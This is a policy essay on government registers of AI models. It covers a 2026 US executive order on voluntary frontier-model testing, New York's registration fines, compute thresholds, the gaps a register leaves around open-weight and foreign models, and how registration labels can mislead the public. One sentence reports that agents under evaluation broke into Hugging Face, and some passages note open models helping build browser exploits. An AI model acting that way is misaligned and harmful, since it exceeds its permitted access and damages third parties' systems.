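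President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software. Its text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells several agencies to build a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of how well a model can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The rest is up to the developer:

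- it may ask the government whether a model still in development is covered;
- if so, it may give officials access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners";
- it may work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore come before release to selected partners, and the public may have to wait longer. An earlier draft had a window of 90 days, and an early unsigned version would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Under the final order, nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

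The arrangement isn't a registry, since no one has to file anything and the order does not provide for a list. But officials can test the models that developers do submit, which is better than trusting the developer's account, as a registrar usually has to. The order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous mainly because it could help design a pathogen would not qualify on that ground.

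Officials finished the detailed framework by the beginning of August but kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that, as of 10 September, neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results of a review or even say whether a company had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have separate voluntary agreements to let CAISI test their models. These agreements show that the largest American developers are willing to co-operate with testing, but not how many models they have submitted under the order.

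Smaller companies have had more trouble finding out what they would be volunteering for. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely absent when the White House previewed the framework. A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups has asked for the framework to be published. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* had already pointed out in August that a company that had not been briefed would have to decide whether to join without seeing the terms.

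### Voluntary in name only?

Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) suggests that taking part in the framework may be close to compulsory in practice for large developers, because a company that stayed out would risk its reputation and attract scrutiny on national security grounds. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian regulator, will decide which models the framework covers.

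Events in the same month strengthened their case. In its letter, the Commerce Department threatened Anthropic with criminal and civil penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody. On 26 June the department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Also on 26 June, another developer announced that it was releasing its new models to a small group first, at the government's request. No rule obliged that developer to agree, but it had just watched the government take a competitor's products off the market.

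The clause against licensing gave Anthropic no protection because it limits only what one section of the order authorises. Elsewhere, the order preserves agencies' powers under existing laws, including export laws.

The same case also counts against a simple version of the argument, because Anthropic had already agreed to let CAISI test its models and the government restricted them anyway. If co-operation doesn't protect a company, fear of what happens to those who stay out is a weaker reason to join. Unspoken pressure also falls unevenly, and can make a scheme feel compulsory only to the companies most likely to volunteer. A company with federal contracts or plans to sell shares has a lot to lose from a dispute with the federal government, whereas a small developer that puts its weights online and has no government business might lose nothing.

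Officials also learn less from a model's absence from a voluntary registry, because its developer may have declined to register it, may think it falls below the threshold, or may never have heard of the scheme. If registration is compulsory and the threshold is clear, an official who finds an unlisted model above the threshold can act. An informal arrangement also depends heavily on who is in office. CAISI has no permanent basis in law, and its previous director lost the job after four days.

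### What made medical researchers register

Clinical trials offer a comparison with AI models. Researchers who ran several trials could once publish the favourable ones and withhold the rest, so doctors saw only the favourable results. A public register makes this harder, because anyone can see that a trial began. A 1997 US law required sponsors to register trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. The government opened its register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but many sponsors still did not register their trials.

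In September 2004 the editors of several leading medical journals, including *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that they would not consider a trial for publication unless its sponsor had registered it. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling patients from July 2005, and trials already under way had until 13 September that year to register. In *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, Deborah Zarin, Tony Tse and Nicholas Ide, who worked on the register, report that the number of registered trials rose 73 per cent over that period, from 13,153 to 22,714.

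Part of the jump was a backlog of older trials that sponsors entered before the September deadline. Public anger also played a part, since New York's attorney general had sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline in 2004 for hiding unfavourable results about an antidepressant. Still, a jump of that size around the deadline is hard to explain without the journals. The editors could not fine anyone, but they controlled publication in their journals, which researchers badly wanted.

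The quality of the entries did not rise as quickly as their number. Companies added 2,670 studies between the two counts, and in 24 per cent of them they left blank the field for the main outcome, the result the trial set out to measure. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether the researchers later changed the main outcome to get a better-looking answer.

Congress went further in 2007 and required sponsors of many trials to report results on the register, generally within a year of completion, with fines of up to $10,000 a day. In *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre examined 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results on time for 41 per cent of the trials, and on time or late for 64 per cent. The FDA had not fined anyone by the time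 the study appeared.

Some of the gap would probably remain even if both duties were enforced equally, because registering a trial takes much less work than reporting its results, and results can embarrass a sponsor. But the figures show that even with a large fine in law, more than a third of the required reports can be missing when sponsors have no reason to expect anyone to collect it.

### New York's $1,000 a day

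New York's penalty for failing to register is a tenth of the maximum Congress set for failing to report trial results. A company that refused to register for a whole year would owe $365,000. That is about 0.07 per cent of annual revenue for a developer just above the law's $500 million threshold, and about 0.04 per cent for Larkspur's group, which has revenue of $1.02 billion. The EU's maximum fine for a missing notification is never below €15 million, which is at least forty times New York's penalty for a full year.

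The $1,000 a day enforces the directory. The Act has larger penalties for breaking its main requirements, on safety documents and incidents. When the attorney general sues over those, a large developer can owe up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

Most large developers will probably file anyway. The form requires little information, and few general counsels would want to explain to the attorney general's new unit why the company skipped it. The trial figures from DeVito and colleagues offer some support for this, since companies complied more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors. The fine is more likely to fail against a developer with a reason to stay off the list, such as one that wants to hide its owners or disputes that the law covers it. Such a company might choose to pay $365,000 a year rather than register.

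McKernon and colleagues foresaw this problem. They would rely mainly on customers, who could lawfully use only registered models, and use fines as a secondary means of enforcement. Business customers would then enforce registration much as medical journals did when they refused to publish unregistered trials. New York bans developers from operating without a current statement, but it doesn't make customers check for one. Once DIGIT publishes its list in January, a bank could look up a developer before signing a contract. The state could start by requiring its own agencies to buy only from developers on the list.

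## Which models does a registry miss?

Fines and customer checks work only on developers that have a duty to register. Many developers have no such duty, or have one that officials can't enforce. A model can escape a register in five main ways:

- its developer is abroad, with no office or bank account within the state's reach;
- it took less compute to train than the threshold;
- its developer has too little revenue;
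- its developer uses it only inside the company;
- someone made it by altering or imitating another developer's model.

These gaps need different remedies. A legislature could close the revenue gap by deleting one clause, but a register can do little about a model file that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### Under the compute threshold

Anyone who knows two facts about a model can estimate its training compute. For each token of training data, the computer performs about six operations per active parameter: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. (Active parameters are the ones a model uses for a given token. Many recent models use only a small part of themselves at a time.) So the rule of thumb is:

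training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training took about 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of New York's. DeepSeek would have had to train a model of this size on about 450 trillion tokens to reach New York's threshold.

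DeepSeek's V4-Pro came much closer to the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). By the rule of thumb, its initial training took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3 per cent below the threshold. DeepSeek then trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding and combined them into one model. If that took even a thirtieth as much compute as the initial training, V4-Pro is over the threshold. The rule of thumb isn't accurate to 3 per cent anyway, so officials would need DeepSeek's own total to be sure.

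Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has estimated the compute of many other models. The table combines some of its figures with rule-of-thumb estimates for DeepSeek-V3 and the two V4 models.

| Model | Released | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above New York's 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Open | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
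| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Open | 4.9 × 10^24 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | Open | 2.5 × 10^24, initial training only | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | Open | 9.7 × 10^24, initial training only | Too close to call | No |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25, speculative | Yes | No |
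| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26, speculative | Yes | Yes |

None of the open-weight models in the table would by itself oblige its developer to register in New York. In the EU, only V4-Pro might trigger the duty to notify, although the Commission could designate any of the others. China's rules require DeepSeek and Moonshot to file the chatbots they offer to the public there, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. The newest models may well exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), appears from its catalogue label to have 55 billion active parameters. A model of that size passes the EU's threshold after training on about 30 trillion tokens, but would need about 300 trillion to pass New York's threshold of 10^26.

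Compute is also a weaker guide to ability than a fixed threshold implies. By Epoch's estimates, xAI used more than 80 times as much compute for Grok 4 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5 six months later, yet the two models score about the same on Epoch's index of general capability. The Grok 4 figure is speculative, but the gap would still be large if it were several times too high. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) has since reported that, in DeepSeek's own tests, a new base model with 8 or 16 billion active parameters performed about as well as V4-Pro's, which has 49 billion. On the same 33 trillion tokens, the new model would have needed at most a third as much compute.

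Some gains come after the initial training. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the Chinese developer Z.ai as saying that it built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from later training. A threshold that counted only the initial training would treat the two as the same model. New York's count includes later training.

Meanwhile, more developers will cross any fixed threshold. Epoch AI dates the first known model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to February 2025 and expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030 if current trends continue. By then, a register using that threshold would list many models well behind the frontier while still missing efficient ones near it.

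Outsiders often can't tell which closed models exceed a compute threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4 took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, a range that includes New York's threshold. DeepSeek, by contrast, publishes enough for anyone to calculate its models' training compute. If developers had to report compute, officials would therefore learn the most about closed models, which the largest American developers make.

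### Foreign, low on revenue or never released

A laboratory in Hangzhou that publishes its model's weights online may have no staff, customers or money in New York. The state's law covers models deployed there, but a fine of $1,000 a day has little effect on a company with no assets the state can seize.

A register of large closed developers could cover nearly all the spending on a marketplace for AI models but much less of the use. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, on traffic at OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers buy access to hundreds of models. Seven of the ten busiest models there in August 2026 were open-weight models from China, but closed-model companies took 96 per cent of model revenue between May and September 2025. Neither figure describes the whole market, since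 many people buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Officials can still examine a foreign open-weight model once its weights are public. CAISI tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, and found its general ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released the previous December. CAISI also found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyber-attacks. A registry filing would also have given officials advance warning and a person to contact.

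New York's revenue test would miss a start-up that has raised $2 billion from investors and trained a model above 10^26 FLOP but has no product yet. The company would stay off the register until its revenue passed $500 million. This is a strange exemption for a directory of contacts, because officials are least likely to have contacts at a new company. The form is so short that legislators could drop the revenue test for registration alone and keep it for the heavier duties.

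The 2024 design does not cover a model that a company only uses internally, even if it does so for years. Such a model can do damage before anyone buys it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open weights. Requiring companies to file before training or before first internal use would close this gap. The rule would still depend heavily on their honesty, because outsiders can find few traces of a model with no customers, apart from the computers that run it.

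### Altered and distilled copies

Someone who downloads V4-Pro and fine-tunes it for a week creates a new model but probably takes on no new legal duty in New York. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original, and few hobbyists or criminals could afford that much.

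Distillation means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. Epoch AI lists it among the ways laboratories with little compute keep up with those that have more, along with copying their methods and finding better ones. The new model's compute total doesn't include the compute used to train the stronger one, so a developer could file an honest figure that made its model look much weaker than it was. The registrar could ask which other models' answers went into the training data, but a developer that had broken another company's terms to get those answers would be reluctant to say.

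### How long does a gap stay harmless?

The best estimates put the most capable open-weight models months behind the closed frontier, so officials who learn about a new danger from a registered closed model may have only months to prepare before open-weight models pose it too. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the gap had averaged four months since January. Its *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts the average at around three months in October 2025.

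The figure also depends on when it is measured, because the lag grows until the next open release. Raschka, using a different index, calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, and Ergo was 177.

Ability in cyber-attacks matters more to a registrar than general ability, and open-weight models have lagged further behind closed ones in it. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of GLM-5.2 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI concluded that the lag was four to seven months, down from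 six to ten for most of 2025. In October, Epoch published Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which estimated a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so the two results don't show that the lag has grown again.

Suppose a registered developer reports in January that its new model can carry out an attack no earlier model could. If the pattern holds, a model with the same ability will become available for anyone to download between May and August. Officials have until then to warn hospitals and get software makers to fix their products. Because the 2024 design calls for updates only twice a year, the register could omit such a discovery for six months. A duty to report major new abilities within days would give officials more time to act.

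The average may not apply to a sudden jump. AISI saw one in April 2026, with the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and said it could not predict from its measurements whether open models would match it. The Decoder reported that in a later joint test by the British and American institutes, Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading US models at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser.

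A model can be dangerous even if it is behind the frontier. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. A registry that omits GLM-5.3 therefore already has a significant gap.

### Banning the use of unregistered models

Hadfield and colleagues propose a ban on unregistered models. The ban would give foreign developers a reason to register even if no court could enforce it against them, because American businesses would otherwise have to stop paying for their models.

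The threat is weaker against a company that gives its weights away, since it earns nothing from a download. Police also have no practical way to know what people run on their own computers. The ban doesn't apply to models below the threshold, so if that were set at 10^26 FLOP, every business in New York could go on using V4-Pro.

A legislature could lower the threshold so that V4-Pro and its rivals had to register, but users would then bear the consequences of the developers' refusal to file. In AISI's network test, a full run cost about $85 with the closed models used for comparison, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Defenders use these models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help it respond to the July break-in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A ban that removed this option during an attack would be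 hard to justify, and American courts might also ask whether it infringed a right to receive foreign material.

A softer version could follow the EU's chemicals register, where importers file registrations. An American company that wanted to offer V4-Pro could register it, copying the model's size and details of its training data from DeepSeek's paper and adding its own test results. Officials would then have a contact in their jurisdiction, though the company would know much less about the model than DeepSeek does.

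### Duties on hosts

Hosts are the websites that distribute weights and the cloud companies that run models for customers. There are far fewer of them than users, and many have offices and assets in the countries that want registers. A law could require them to check for a registration number before offering a model above the threshold.

This would work best for the largest models. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Most people who download the weights can't use them without renting machines. Smaller models are harder to control this way, and they improve quickly. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

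Identifying a model is also difficult. A website can compare a file's digital fingerprint with a list, but changing a single parameter changes the fingerprint. A cloud company that rents out bare machines may not know what its customers run on them, and finding out would mean looking through their private files. Anyone refused by an American host could try one in another country. Duties on hosts would therefore catch careless offenders and businesses that don't try to hide, and slow down the rest.

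### Recognising other countries' registers

Two countries could agree to accept each other's filings, so that a developer registered in one would not have to register in the other. McKernon and colleagues want national registers to follow common international standards partly for this reason. They also hope common standards would help governments share information quickly in an emergency.

The registers currently have too little in common to accept each other's filings. If New York accepted a Chinese filing number, it would learn the names of the product and the company but not how much compute the model had used. Even the confidential part of a Chinese file deals mostly with content rules that have no American equivalent. A lab that released weights abroad without offering a service to the public in China might have no Chinese number.

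Governments would also have to trust each other with secrets. To read a confidential file on a Chinese model, the United States would probably have to offer files on American ones in return. Close allies are more likely to agree to such an exchange. The joint test of Kimi K3 suggests that they may find it easier to start by sharing test results for open models, which contain no developer's secrets. Recognition between allies would mostly save paperwork for companies that already file, and would add few of the missing models.

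### Thresholds based on capability

A register could instead list any model that can do something dangerous, however little compute it used. The 2024 proposal partly does this. V4-Pro meets none of the proposal's three size tests, but a fourth test covers models above 10^23 FLOP that have been shown to make cyber-attacks easier. AISI's results could mean that both V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 meet this test.

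A model's measured ability depends on the test. On AISI's short tasks, V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, but in the simulated network it fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model than Opus. A threshold set between those two Claude models would include V4-Pro under one test and exclude it under the other. Results also depend on how hard the tester tries to bring out a model's abilities. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't tune its setup to get the most out of them, and a developer that wanted to stay off a register would have an incentive to try even less.

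Officials can test open-weight models themselves and register them without waiting for a filing. The EU's power to designate models comes close to this. Testing by officials is probably the best way to cover foreign and low-compute models, because it doesn't need the developer's co-operation. It does need skilled testers, who would have to concentrate on the few most capable releases rather than thousands of variants. The White House framework of 2026 also selects models by capability, but according to The Next Web, it leaves out open-source ones so far.

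### Weights that people have already downloaded

A developer can't recall a model's weights the way a manufacturer can recall a faulty medical pump. A copy of the weights has no serial number, works offline, and can be copied any number of times. AISI points out that the developer can't monitor its use either.

If officials struck a released open-weight model off the register, law-abiding companies would know to stop using it and hosts could delete their copies, but other copies would keep working. Officials can therefore hope to persuade a developer to wait only if the model is registered before release. The fourth test in the 2024 design could come too late, because the evidence that a model helps attackers may emerge only after its weights are public.

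### Does a partial list defeat the purpose?

Critics argue that a register with these gaps burdens the companies that least need watching, because OpenAI will register and a criminal with a modified copy of GLM-5.3 won't. Hadfield and colleagues accept that most or all of those who comply will mean no harm. They argue that this is still useful, because once the honest developers have registered, the police can look more closely at those who avoided it.

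That argument assumes that nearly every unlisted developer is avoiding a duty to register, but under the present thresholds most of them have no such duty. DeepSeek's absence from New York's register would show only that the law didn't cover it or that the state couldn't make it file. The sorting would work better with a lower threshold and a form so short that an honest developer had no reason to skip it.

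Supporters have a better argument, which is that the most advanced work is concentrated in a few large companies. In AISI's tests, the most capable models have always been closed. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model at its release, significantly less capable in cyber-attacks than the strongest closed American models. If a new danger usually appears first at one of a few large companies, a register of those companies can provide early warning without listing anyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI made the two models behind April's jump, and both companies are likely to be on New York's list. But the list would have to include test results to be useful in such a case, and New York's doesn't.

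The disagreement is partly about which harms matter most. Someone worried about a model that no one can control will focus first on the companies training the largest models, and may be satisfied with a short list. Someone worried about ransomware will care more about the models gangs can download for free, even those that are six months old. A critic of open release told The Next Web that these gangs can change their methods in a week, while a hospital can't. Against ransomware, officials would achieve more by testing open models as they appear and speeding up security fixes than by adding entries to a register.

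## Does registration make people trust a model more than they should?

A partial list does more harm when people forget that it is partial. Even a complete list can mislead, because an official entry looks like a judgement when it is usually just a record of what a developer filed. People can draw three wrong conclusions from a register of AI models:

- a customer sees that a model is registered and assumes that the state has approved it;
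- an official reads the list and assumes that it covers the whole field;
- voters or legislators hear that a register exists and assume that someone is supervising the models on it.

A confidential register gives advertisers less to boast about, but officials can misread a secret list as easily as a public one.

### What does an entry verify?

If Larkspur filed an entry for Finch under the 2024 American design, an official could check some of it from her desk. She could look the company up in Texas business records, call the emergency contact and confirm that no field was blank. She could also use the rule of thumb for training compute to check whether the figures for Finch's initial training were consistent, but they would still be consistent if Larkspur had halved both the token count and the compute.

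She would have to take Larkspur's word for the test results and for how it protects the weights, unless somebody reran the tests or visited the company. An entry can also be accurate in every field and still describe a dangerous model, such as one that helps beginners attack a power grid.

"Registered" also means different things in different regimes. Once Larkspur has filed in New York, it could truthfully write "registered with New York State" under Finch's chat window, even though the statement it filed need not mention Finch. A Chinese app may display a filing number because its provider completed a form after launch, or because officials examined a safety assessment before launch. Some entries in the EU's planned database will record a provider's own claim that its system is not high-risk, which readers could mistake for the Commission's opinion.

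### A hundred invented models

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are 100 models, of which 10 are hazardous. Developers register 80 models, including 4 of the hazardous ones.

| | Harmless | Hazardous | Total | Share hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered | 76 | 4 | 80 | 5% |
| Unregistered | 14 | 6 | 20 | 30% |
| All models | 90 | 10 | 100 | 10% |

A customer who chooses a registered model halves her risk of getting a hazardous one, from 10 per cent across all 100 models to 5 per cent. She would still be wrong to treat registration as approval, since four of the 80 registered models are hazardous. An official who treated all 20 unregistered models as threats would be wrong about 14 of them.

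The list is informative here only because harmless models are more likely to be on it. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, worked out the general condition from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. If *s* means that a website has a seal and *t* means that it is trustworthy, the seal should raise a customer's confidence only if:

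P(s | t) > P(s | not t)

In other words, trustworthy sites must have the seal more often than untrustworthy ones. The invented register meets this condition because it lists 84 per cent of the harmless models and 40 per cent of the hazardous ones.

Now suppose that the law requires all 100 models to register and every developer complies. Ten per cent of registered models are then hazardous, the same share as among models in general. So if compulsory registration achieved the full compliance its supporters want, customers could not use a "registered" label to judge how likely a model is to be hazardous.

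A voluntary register could even produce what economists call adverse selection, with worse models more likely to be registered. This could happen if the developers of hazardous models were keener than others to look respectable. If 10 of 100 models were hazardous, and developers registered 9 of those 10 but only 71 of the other 90, about 11 per cent of registered models would be hazardous, against 5 per cent of unregistered ones.

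A compute threshold can make registered models more likely to be hazardous than unregistered ones. Suppose all 100 large models above the threshold register and 10 of them are hazardous, while 9 of the 900 small models below it are hazardous. A registered model is then ten times as likely to be hazardous as an unregistered one. Legislators who set a threshold to catch the most capable models are requiring registration for the ones that worry them most, so registration should give customers little reassurance.

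### Websites with a seal of trust

Edelman studied a real case, the privacy seals that organisations such as TRUSTe sold to websites in the 2000s. Sites could display the seals where customers signed up or paid, and Microsoft and eBay both showed TRUSTe's. Edelman took roughly half a million of the most popular websites and compared the seal-holders with the rest, using safety data from the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software gave each web form a new email address and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also used virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan for spyware.

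Of 924 popular sites with TRUSTe's seal, 50 (5.4 per cent) were untrustworthy by these measures, compared with 2.5 per cent of sites without the seal. The gap remained after Edelman adjusted for popularity and type of site, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which can fail the tests in more ways than a simple page can.

TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments, much as a registry relies on developers' filings. It cleared Gratis Internet after users complained in 2004, but New York's attorney general later found that the company had sold the details of 7.2 million users in violation of its privacy policy. TRUSTe's terms forbade users to rely on its certifications.

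TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding when an early version of the study circulated, replying that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful site had to change something first. Both sides could be right, because TRUSTe checked how sites handled personal information, whereas SiteAdvisor looked for spam and spyware. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman defended the finding by arguing that users took the seal as a sign of good conduct in general. If so, they assumed TRUSTe had made checks that it hadn't. Edelman also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

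He found a better record at BBBOnLine, a rival that examined applicants more closely. Only 3 of its 287 sites were untrustworthy. This is weak evidence that stricter checks work, because the difference was not statistically significant. Among sites with forms or downloads, his estimate was in the opposite direction, though also not significant. BBBOnLine was slow to process applications, and it later closed the programme to new members.

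Edelman's result applies most directly to voluntary registers. A compulsory register leaves less room for adverse selection, because developers can't choose whether to file. But they might still choose whether to advertise that they're registered, and a little-known company has more to gain from an official-looking badge than a famous one does.

### Certificates that the FDA never issued

The FDA's register of medical device factories is a closer parallel, since filing is generally compulsory and the FDA accepts filings without approving anything. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Misbranding by reference to establishment registration or to registration number* (2014), a company misbrands its product if it "creates an impression of official approval because of registration". The FDA also warns consumers that sellers may use phrases such as "FDA Registered" to mislead them, and that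 it does not issue registration certificates for devices.

Sellers displayed such certificates anyway, especially when demand for masks and tests rose during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some of the certificates carried the FDA's logo. Four FDA officials (Shaw-Dore, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) wrote in *China Office Sees Increase in Use of Misleading Medical Device Registration “Certificates”* that buyers were likely to take them as proof of review and approval. In March 2021 the agency asked 25 companies, 16 in China and nine in the United States, to stop issuing the certificates.

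The law firm Goodwin found thirteen FDA warning letters under the misbranding rule since 2017 (*Avoiding Misbranding*, 2022). Twelve were about masks and antibody tests during the pandemic, and in nearly all of those twelve cases the company's website displayed an unofficial certificate.

These figures are counts of the agency's letters, so they can't show how many hospitals or shoppers misunderstood a certificate. But sellers would have had little reason to use documents that the FDA had never issued unless they expected them to impress buyers, and the rule did not deter them.

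### A public stamp for registered models

McKernon and colleagues propose letting developers display a logo for registered models, similar to the certificates that the FDA refuses to issue. At one point they call the logo a "stamp of approval", although no one approves models under their proposal.

Supporters of registration compare a registration stamp to the padlock that web browsers have shown beside an address, but the comparison supports their critics at least as well. A padlock means the connection to the website is encrypted, so outsiders can't easily read what a customer types. A fraudulent shop can have an encrypted connection too. Someone who takes the padlock as a sign of an honest shop is making much the same mistake as someone who takes the stamp as a sign of a safe model.

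McKernon and colleagues recognise part of the danger. They warn elsewhere of "safety-washing", where the public believes a model is safe because it has passed tests too narrow to show that it is. They also want a public education programme to explain the stamp, so that businesses can recognise registered models quickly.

The searchable public list McKernon and colleagues also propose would serve that purpose without a stamp, and a search is harder to fake than a stamp. Ordinary users would see the stamp most often, but McKernon and colleagues don't expect users to do much of the enforcing and think prosecuting them would waste public money. A registry could reasonably offer the searchable list without the stamp.

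The evidence from websites and medical devices is indirect because neither involved AI models, and McKernon and colleagues support the stamp with the padlock analogy rather than a test on users. A government could test a stamp cheaply before adopting it. It could show three groups the same chatbot, with a stamp, with a plain registration number or with neither, and ask each person what the state had checked and whether they would trust the chatbot with a medical question. If the group that saw the stamp trusted the chatbot more but understood no better what the state had checked, the stamp would be doing harm.

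### Amsterdam and Helsinki

Registers of the algorithms that governments use provide better evidence on the other two mistakes, which are treating a list as complete and treating it as supervision. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened theirs in September 2020, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi praised them in an editorial less than a month later. He thought they could help people see AI as an ordinary public utility and create a culture in which users watch over the services that affect them. In his view, the mere possibility that someone was watching was enough to improve how a city used AI.

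Cath and Jansen (2021), in *Dutch Comfort*, replied that there was very little to watch. Helsinki's register had five entries, which mainly described chatbots for city services. Amsterdam's had three, covering automated parking checks, software that sorted complaints about public spaces, and an algorithm that estimated whether someone was illegally renting out a home to tourists.

Neither register included systems for policing or welfare, where mistakes can do the most harm. In 2021 the Dutch government resigned after the tax office, relying partly on automated systems, had wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud. A city register would not have covered those systems, because a national agency ran them. Amsterdam's entry on parking also left out the scanning cars that private companies drove through the same streets.

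Filing was voluntary, and entries could become harder to find. In 2021 Amsterdam removed two entries from its register's home page, including one for a system that monitored whether people kept a metre and a half apart during the pandemic. That entry was still elsewhere on the website, and Cath and Jansen could not tell why the city had moved it.

Some critics call praise for the limited disclosure in city AI registers "ethics theater", by analogy with security measures that make people feel safe without protecting them. They also think a register doesn't address an earlier question, whether the city should use a given system at all. The city has usually made that decision by the time an entry appears.

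Floridi expected cities to add more systems later, and he accepted that transparency alone can't create trust. Cath and Jansen called the registers a laudable first step. They disagree mainly about what a short, voluntary list does in the meantime. Neither side measured whether Amsterdam residents trusted the city's algorithms more after the register opened, or whether officials behaved better because someone might be looking. Judging by the entries, Cath and Jansen have the stronger case, because the cities chose which systems to list and residents can't watch a system they don't know exists.

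Both the public and regulators can also mistake a private scheme for supervision. In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) endorsed website seals as an alternative to comprehensive privacy regulation, naming TRUSTe and BBBOnLine. Edelman suggested that the FTC might reconsider in light of his results. A legislature could make a similar mistake with AI by treating a register as a reason not to pay for inspectors.

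### What the Dutch auditors found

The Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations which AI systems they were using or had used. The organisations reported 433 systems, only 5 per cent of which were in the national Algorithm Register, according to the court's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024).

That share makes the register look worse than it was. Five per cent of 433 is about 22 systems, but the 433 include 141 that the organisations had stopped using and 167 that were still experimental. That leaves about 125 in regular use. If all 22 registered systems were among them, the register covered about a sixth of the systems in regular use. DataGuidance's *Netherlands* also points out that the organisations did not have to register every system. But the 433 came from the organisations' own answers, so the auditors could have missed systems that the organisations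 forgot or chose not to mention.

An official who used the register to judge how much AI the Dutch state was using would still have been badly misled. The register has since grown, and after parliament complained, ministries promised to add their high-risk systems. The Dutch share can't be applied to Britain or the United States, where public bodies have their own rules about what to list. New York City's register, for instance, is meant for tools that support an agency's decisions and have a material effect on the public, so a system missing from it isn't necessarily an error.

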